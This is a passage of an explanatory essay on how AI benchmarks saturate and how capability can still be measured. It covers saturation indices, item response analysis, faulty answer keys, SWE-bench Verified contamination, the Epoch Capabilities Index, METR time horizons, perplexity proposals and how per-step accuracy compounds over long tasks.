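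The default calculation errs the other way, by allowing too much for error. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, it puts the gap between first and fifth at only 1.2 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues suggest for telling two models apart. A high index therefore means that the leading scores are close together relative to a generous margin of error. Some generosity is reasonable, since leaderboards also differ in their prompts and grading, which the formula doesn't account for. But when a benchmark is called saturated because of this index, A's 95% and B's 98% may still be reliably different, especially if the benchmark is large.

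Akhtar and colleagues' own sensitivity analysis supports this. When they counted every item instead of taking the square root, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order from most to least saturated (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five categories, which run from very low to very high. Ignoring the number of items gave a correlation of 0.88 and kept 23% in the same category, while using the top three models instead of the top five gave 0.92 and 48%. They note that most of the moves were to a neighbouring category. I would therefore trust the order but not the figure of 29, which could only fall if every item counted.

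### Age, expert authors and secret questions

Among benchmarks from the past two years, 42.9% are saturated by this measure, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend alone is not statistically significant, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the properties. The result for items partly reflects how the index is calculated, since more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of tuning models against a fixed benchmark bring the leading scores closer together, though they say their data can't establish why age matters. Older benchmarks were also designed for weaker models.

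A benchmark's popularity made no clear difference once the team accounted for age, and neither did whether it used multiple-choice or free-form answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average.

Akhtar and colleagues also reject the idea that keeping test questions private delays saturation. Their evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks are private and such a small sample could easily miss a moderate benefit. Private questions may also keep scores meaningful without delaying saturation, since models can converge near the top of a test that none of them has seen.

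Expert authorship looks more promising. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and several, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leading models after years of use. Because the groups differ in age overall, the team concludes only that expert and adversarial design may help limit saturation.

### Low scores and poor precision on the same exam

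Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, and its organisers screened out questions that the models of the time could reliably answer. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, still found signs of the loss of precision that easy items cause.

Sharma and colleagues tested 37 models on the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and kept the 29 models with nearly complete answers. They excluded 85 questions that all 29 models missed. Average accuracy on the remaining 428 was 17%. They then fitted a two-parameter item response model and calculated the test information, a measure of how precisely the questions estimate ability, at each ability level. It peaked at −0.35, close to where most of the models were, and dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest were. Claude Opus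 4.7 had the highest estimated ability, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A low average score, here 17% across 29 models, doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures the strongest models precisely. Precision depends on how many questions those models have a moderate chance of solving, which can't be determined from the average.

The study also tested whether the exam's eight subject scores measure different abilities. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, compared with 3.1% by chance in simulations with the same number of models and a single underlying ability. One general ability therefore seems to dominate, and a model's chemistry and physics scores largely measure that same ability. There may still be smaller differences between subjects, because the order of the models changed more from subject to subject than a single ability would produce. The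 typical rank correlation between two subjects was 0.43, compared with about 0.68 expected from a single ability.

These results come from about a fifth of the exam, one answer per question and a small group of models. The item estimates and the location of the information peak also shifted when the fitting program started from different random values. Between 14% and 26% of the questions had such extreme discrimination estimates that the team capped them at 5. A capped question carries 25 times the weight of a question with a discrimination of 1, so a modest number of unstable estimates can shape the whole curve. The two-parameter model also doesn't account for lucky guesses, which matters when average accuracy is 17% and some questions have only two options.

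Some of the 85 questions that every model missed may separate stronger models than the ones tested, so dropping them could make the exam look less precise for top models than it is. The study is therefore better evidence that precision declines at the top than of how steeply it declines.

It doesn't necessarily conflict with the low saturation index for the same exam. An 11-point gap between the first and fifth models is easy to detect with 2,500 questions. Telling the first model from the second is harder, and the comparison between A and B is more like that one.

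### Wrong answer keys

When scores are close to a benchmark's maximum, each remaining error matters more, including errors in the answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong answers in the keys by checking which models disagreed with them. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were factual tests, and four tested how well a model judges other models' answers.

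The method fitted two curves to each item, one assuming that an extremely strong model would always match the answer key and the other assuming that it never would. If the second curve fits better, weaker models tend to accept the keyed answer and stronger models tend to reject it, which suggests that the key is wrong. The method flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag.

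GPT-5.4 supplied those verdicts by weighing the judgments of several strong models. The method also relies on strong models' judgments, so the check is not fully independent of it. Land and Bikel inspected the top items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 identified many real errors but sometimes marked a key as correct when the question was a matter of opinion. They also warn that strong models can all give the same plausible wrong answer, so a flag is a reason to review an item but not enough to change its key.

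Many of the errors came from mechanical rules. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the response marked as better claimed that women are expected to lead meetings. Other errors were carried over from earlier benchmarks, as when a test builder reused GSM8K questions without rechecking the answers.

The share of suspicious items ranged from under 1% in multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH to 32% in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, one of the tests of judging. The rate for the MATH items was about 0.4%, which would mean about two bad items in MATH-500. The top model missed only four items, so wrong answers in the key could account for half of its errors, but they couldn't produce a gap of three points, or 15 items, between A and B. On the RM-Bench section, they could easily produce a three-point gap.

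Wrong answer keys can also reveal that a model has seen the answers. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that scores other models' responses during training), matched the suspicious keys on the judging benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because Skywork has not released the training data.

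### SWE-bench Verified

The two problems occurred together on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. OpenAI's audit covered tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of these tasks, the automatic tests accepted only a particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, but its description included only one, in a mathematical function.

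The audited problems were hard for a strong model, so the defect rate across the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. But they also determine how the leading models rank. If all 82 or so defective problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

Some models had information that the problem descriptions didn't contain. One problem required a parameter, `edit_only`, that its description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning mentioned that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized material over as many as 15 turns. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the exact change that fixed it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's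 comment word for word.

A defective item lowers every model's score on a test that no model has seen, but once the solutions have leaked, it favors the models that remember them best. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points on a 500-item benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. A gap of three or even six points on this benchmark could therefore come from memory alone. Memory may not explain the whole six-month gain, because OpenAI did not show how many of those tasks earlier models had also solved. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

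### Hardt on rankings and scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks have worked because their rankings are much more dependable than their scores.

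His evidence comes mainly from image recognition. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They trained the major model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

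Hardt doesn't expect the same stability from language models. The older models were all trained on the same data, but language models are trained on huge collections of text that differ between developers, and some will have seen far more material resembling the test. He compares them to two students, the weaker of whom has crammed for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test.

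*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries a version of this that needs no separate training data. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, before the extra preparation, but much more similarly after it. The preparation preserved the agreement between two other benchmarks whose rankings already matched. Part of the disagreement between tests therefore seems to come from how familiar each model is with a test's style. If B's three-point lead disappeared after A had the same preparation, the lead would be little evidence of which model is better on unfamiliar problems, though it could still matter to someone whose work looks exactly like the test.

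Hardt also notes that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. Hardt adds that as models overtake the people who evaluate them, testers are turning to other models as judges. If the model being tested is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

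Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* helps reconcile Hardt with the critics of benchmarks by distinguishing two uses. A benchmark used as a compass needs only to put models in the right order, while one used as a certificate must show that a model has reached a certain level. Defenders usually have the compass in mind, and critics the certificate. The essay adds that a benchmark can't be assumed to be reliable even as a compass. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes how errors in the questions can promote a weaker model and penalise a better one. The rebuilding of ImageNet and Hardt's examples are both weaker evidence about two models three points apart, because a few bad questions could reverse their order.

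### Repeated and varied trials

Testers can sometimes recover differences without writing harder questions by giving the same test several times and counting an item only if the model gets it right every time. Suppose models A and B take a 200-item test five times, and on each try A has a 95% chance of getting any given item right and B has a 98% chance. A would get 77% of the items right all five times, and B 90%. The gap grows from 3 points on a single run to 13, and from 1.6 standard errors to 3.6.

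The strict scoring rule makes the gap look larger, but the precision comes from the extra trials. Averaging the five runs would leave the gap at 3 points and put it at 3.7 standard errors, slightly more than under the strict rule. The strict rule is still useful when the work requires a model to be right every time.

Repeating the same questions helps only if the models' errors vary between runs. If A always fails the same ten items and B always fails the same four, five runs give no more information than one, and the scores stay at 95% and 98% under either rule. Close variants of the questions can show whether A has a general weakness or failed only because of how those ten questions were worded.

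## Scales that join many tests into one measure

Harder items restore the precision that a saturated benchmark has lost, but a harder benchmark also has a new scale, so 95% on the old test can't be compared with 49% on the new one without a link between them. The main solution is to estimate the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models together, using models that took more than one test to link the scales.

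### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a scale of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic S-curve. This is the two-parameter item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. The slope, α, is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard.

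When one model takes two tests, its scores show how far apart the tests are in difficulty. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and an older model scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. On the logistic curve, those scores place the model two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the hard test is three units harder. If A and B take only the hard test and score 49% and 71%, they are about 2.9 and 3.9 units above the easy test, where the formula predicts they would score 95% and 98%.

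In practice, the scores that link the benchmarks are sparse. After dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The formula also doesn't set the scale's zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, an easy test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, which has no maximum, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

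Scores near a benchmark's ceiling have little influence on a model's estimated capability. The fitting procedure minimises squared errors in the predicted scores, and near 100% the predicted score barely moves when capability changes. A benchmark on which a model scores 95% has about one twenty-eighth of the influence that a benchmark with the same slope would have at 50%. The index therefore separates A from B almost entirely by their results on harder tests. If they haven't taken any, the index can't separate them much better than the saturated benchmark did.

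An index that combines many tests can separate models that tie on one of them, if the models have also taken harder tests. In data published by Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini on its high reasoning setting and GPT-5 on its medium setting both scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. On the much harder FrontierMath, GPT-5 mini scored 20% and GPT-5 scored 25%. The index, which also includes their other results, put GPT-5 mini at 144 and GPT-5 at 150.

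One number can't describe everything a model does. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average, but some models consistently departed from its predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information about the models. Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI warns that it overestimates models whose developers have tuned them for particular tests.

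### How precisely it places the leaders

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model. These were the top five on 1 September 2026, with one from slightly further down:

| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 |
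| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of one another, and each model's interval is about six points wide, so the index provides almost no basis for ranking them. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 1.4 points is about five weeks of progress.

The intervals probably make comparisons between models look somewhat less certain than they are. The scale fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by definition, so those models have no interval, and uncertainty grows with distance from them. For example, StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a weak model from 2023, has an index of 54 and an interval from 33 to 72. Some of the uncertainty about the leaders is about how far the whole group is above GPT-5, and that part cancels when we compare the leaders with each other. Overlapping intervals alone therefore don't show that two models are indistinguishable.

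Ho and colleagues also suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of their scores therefore come from the flat bottom of the curve. These benchmarks matter most for placing the strongest models.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, built a scale with more familiar units. It pays skilled people to do software tasks under the same conditions as the models and records how long the people take. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Measuring in time addresses the complaint in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores lack natural units.

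Underneath is nearly the same formula. METR models the chance that an AI model completes a task as

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and h is the model's time horizon. If we call log h the capability and log t the difficulty, this is Epoch's equation, apart from two changes. The difficulty of each task comes from the human times and not from the models' results, and the slope, β, belongs to the model instead of the test. The slope determines the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the 80% horizon was only a little over one.

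People often misread the time horizon. A lead author on METR's original paper explains that a four-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for four hours, since models are usually much faster than people. Nor does it mean that someone can safely hand over any shorter task. The horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR tested, mostly self-contained software and research work that a program can grade. With the same method, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

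### The ceiling on time horizons

METR joined easy and hard tasks into one scale, but this only postponed saturation. The suite it used until mid-2026 had 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours and only five that were 16 hours or longer. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is almost a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

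METR also tested how much the estimates depend on its own modelling choices. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at the time, so its estimates were the most sensitive to those choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different but reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Down by perhaps 30%; anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
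| Capping every task at 8 hours | Down by 10% to 15% for recent models |

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these. It is the main reason the published intervals are so wide, often extending by a factor of two in each direction.

When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this gave the model more successes. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to correct the estimate. The same failures that keep a model from earning the last points on an easy benchmark can therefore lengthen its estimated time horizon.

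The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When a task has no usable attempt, an expert estimates the time instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%. The longest task times are likely to be overestimates, because the largest values in any noisy set tend to have the largest upward errors. That would inflate the horizons of the best models most.

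The growth rate is much more robust than any single horizon. When METR (2026) switched to the 228-task suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, yet the new doubling time stayed within the old confidence interval. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would be more serious. It could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to faster people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

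A robust trend is little help in choosing between A and B. The METR author writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Very high reliability is even harder to measure. To estimate a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

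### Longer tasks

In November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, doubling every 3.6 months.

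METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Every model currently fails the first task, so, like a saturated test, it cannot separate them. But it shows that a model can score high on the time-horizon scale and still fail at a kind of work the scale was not built on.

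### Are the steps equal?

Gregory Lewis's argument that AI capability has no constant unit also applies to these joined scales. In his August 2026 essay, he argues that the size of their steps comes from the curve the analyst assumes and the benchmarks people happened to build, both of which have little to do with the models.

The choice of curve matters most near the ceiling. The logistic curve is a convention, and other S-curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. Each one implies a different size for B's lead over A:

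| Assumed curve | 95% to 98% is as large a step as 50% to |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 53% |
| Cumulative normal | 66% |
| Logistic | 72% |
| Cauchy (very thick tails) | 97% |

METR tried the Cauchy curve among its alternatives, so this choice arises in practice. All four curves give nearly the same result on the hard test, where A scored 49% and B scored 71%, because each makes that step about as large as one from 50% to 72%. A test of the right difficulty therefore makes the estimate of the gap less dependent on the choice of curve, as well as more precise. But the curves still give different results when that test is joined to easier and harder ones, so the distance between B and a much weaker model depends on which curve is assumed.

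Lewis's second point is that benchmarks and models develop together. People build benchmarks to separate current models and discard them when they no longer do. If progress were slowing down but each new benchmark packed its tasks into a narrower band of difficulty, small improvements would produce large jumps in score, and progress could look steady. The slope in Epoch's formula is supposed to correct for this, but it can do so only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, whether the subject is chess puzzles or software repair. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Schools have a similar problem when they join the tests for successive years into one scale, because the choice of method can determine whether pupils' progress seems to speed up or slow down.

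Lewis applies the argument to an apparent acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and by 14 points a year since. Time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. But developers also began releasing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning then, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. METR's suite changes in a similar way, from very short tasks to longer ones that probably discriminate more sharply. The two scales could both show an acceleration because both switched to reasoning tests when reasoning models arrived.

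This explanation is possible but unproven. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive and guesses that the acceleration would survive a different choice of curve. Reasoning models may simply have been a large advance. Ho and colleagues' test for accelerations is also weak evidence by itself, since it falsely detected one in 38% of simulations in which progress was steady.

It is also unclear whether to measure growth in time horizons in hours or in doublings. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis observes that if capability is proportional to the horizon, that one update was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Yet it was only 1.3 doublings, and on Epoch's index it was 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Lewis suggests that the hours grow so fast because the time humans need to solve a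 problem grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child can take weeks over a problem that a mathematician solves in minutes, but few people would conclude that the mathematician is thousands of times more able.

Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 models, estimating from the results how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line. It corrects METR's conversion from time to difficulty, but it still measures difficulty on a logistic scale, so it doesn't address Lewis's more general objection.

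### The case for a linear index

Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true in the sense that, if the logistic formula holds, ten more points multiply the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts.

The index also correlates with quantities that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues did not use release dates or computing power in the fit, but the capabilities of frontier models rose roughly linearly over time, and capability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They then fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon on 60% of the models the two datasets shared. On the other 40%, the line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that when the index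 was launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's figure.

So the gently rising line on one chart and the exponential on the other show much the same result in different units. The similar spacing of models by two methods, one of which relies on human working times, is reassuring. But it doesn't settle whether the spacing is right, because nobody has shown that capability in any broader sense rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute or of human time. Epoch AI concedes part of this, noting that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. A linear index is a sensible working assumption for predicting benchmark scores, but a claim such as "this year's advance was twice last year's" depends mostly on that assumption.

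Many useful conclusions depend only on the order of the models' scores. One is whether a new model has passed an older one whose abilities people already know, a comparison that safety thresholds would often use. Another is how many months one developer is behind another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 157.3 in July 2026, and the first model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change this lag, but errors in the scores would. Across Kimi K3's 90% interval, the lag ranges from about three to seven months.

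Claims that progress is accelerating, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, are valid only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the index. The same condition applies to the claim that the gap between A and B is small because it is only a point or two. Showing that such a gap is small requires connecting the index to an outcome outside it.

### Pretraining loss

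A different approach avoids questions and answer keys altogether. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of

−ln p

over all the tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, exp(loss). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

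Loss does not saturate easily. Text is partly unpredictable, so there is a lowest achievable loss, but nobody knows exactly what it is, and models don't run out of hard tokens the way they run out of hard exam questions. Loss can also be measured very precisely. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 2 and are independent, averaging over ten million tokens gives a standard error of 0.0006. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real error is larger, but a tester can reduce it by adding more text.

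In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and that a company be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The figures include models with nearly equal loss but different capability indices.

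Those pairs are a more basic problem than unequal steps, because loss fails to put the models in order. Epoch's data include a case that shows why. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, so the two share the same pretraining and therefore the same pretraining loss. Yet V3 has an index of 133 and R1 has one of 140, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The difference is about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

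Kaplan also argued that limiting loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A company near the limit could stop improving its base model and put its effort into this later training. It could also let the finished model reason for longer. In an earlier version of Epoch's index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of it.

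## How a small difference in accuracy can become a large difference in results

A capability index can show that B is ahead of A, but not how much more work B can finish. For a job made of steps that must all go right, there is a simple formula. If the job has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability

p^n

Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length of job that a model completes half the time:

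n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy on each step | Length completed half the time | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.5% |
| 95% (model A) | 14 | 8% |
| 98% (model B) | 34 | 36% |
| 99% | 69 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 95% |

When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. For a chain of steps, the most useful description of B's lead is therefore the 60% cut in errors, which makes the chain about 2.5 times as long. Adding the same three points to a score of 50% would lengthen the chain only from 1 step to 1.1.

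### Testing the formula on long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula by assuming that step accuracy stays constant and that a model never corrects a mistake. They argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. To go from 16 steps to 32, a model must raise its step accuracy from 95.8% to 97.9%, a gain of 2.1 points. The next doubling takes 1.1 points, and the one after that about half a point. Scores on single steps would seem to level off while the length of job a model could complete kept doubling.

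Their experiments use a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Seven open models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

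Larger models lasted longer, even when their first-step accuracy was no better. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which breaks the formula's first assumption. To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models got worse even when all the earlier answers were right, so the length of the conversation was part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided that decline, but were still less accurate when the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

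The team also gave reasoning models many words at once to find the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally and independently likely to fail, GPT-5's step accuracy would be about 99.99% and Gemini's 99.8%. On a 500-item test of single steps, GPT-5 would miss 0.05 items on average and Gemini 0.9. Their scores would be almost the same, even though GPT-5 can handle a list 18 times as long. These are 2025 models, and a short program could do the sum perfectly. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real jobs.

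### Ord's half-life

Real jobs rarely divide into equal steps. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by human working time instead. He proposed that an AI agent, a model that carries out a task on its own, has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

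0.5^(t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The length it can complete 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. For 99% reliability it is about a seventieth, and for 99.9% about a seven-hundredth.

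Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. But models were somewhat less reliable on shorter tasks than the curve predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With a constant hazard (the chance of failing at the next moment), they would be about three times shorter.

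In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve,

exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6. This matters a great deal for high reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes under a constant hazard, but only about half a minute with k at 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

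A falling hazard could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a long job goes on, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with a probability of 90% and each hour of a hard task with a probability of 30%. If half the tasks are of each kind, it completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. This means it gets through the second hour of 75% of the tasks that reach it. The hazard therefore appears to fall from 40% to 25%, even though it is constant within each task, because most of the tasks that reach the second hour are easy.

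Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, however precisely they are measured. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a similar task twice as long. If the hazard falls during a task, the agent is more likely to succeed once at the longer task than twice at the shorter one.

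Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The hazard appeared to rise for the five strongest models in METR's older dataset. In the newer dataset, three of the five leading models that Zhao could test with runs from separate sessions showed a rise, but in a broader test of ten leading models, the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually timed. The test also assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. Longer tasks may instead be harder for AI per human minute, which could also explain a rise, and METR's data can't show which explanation is right.

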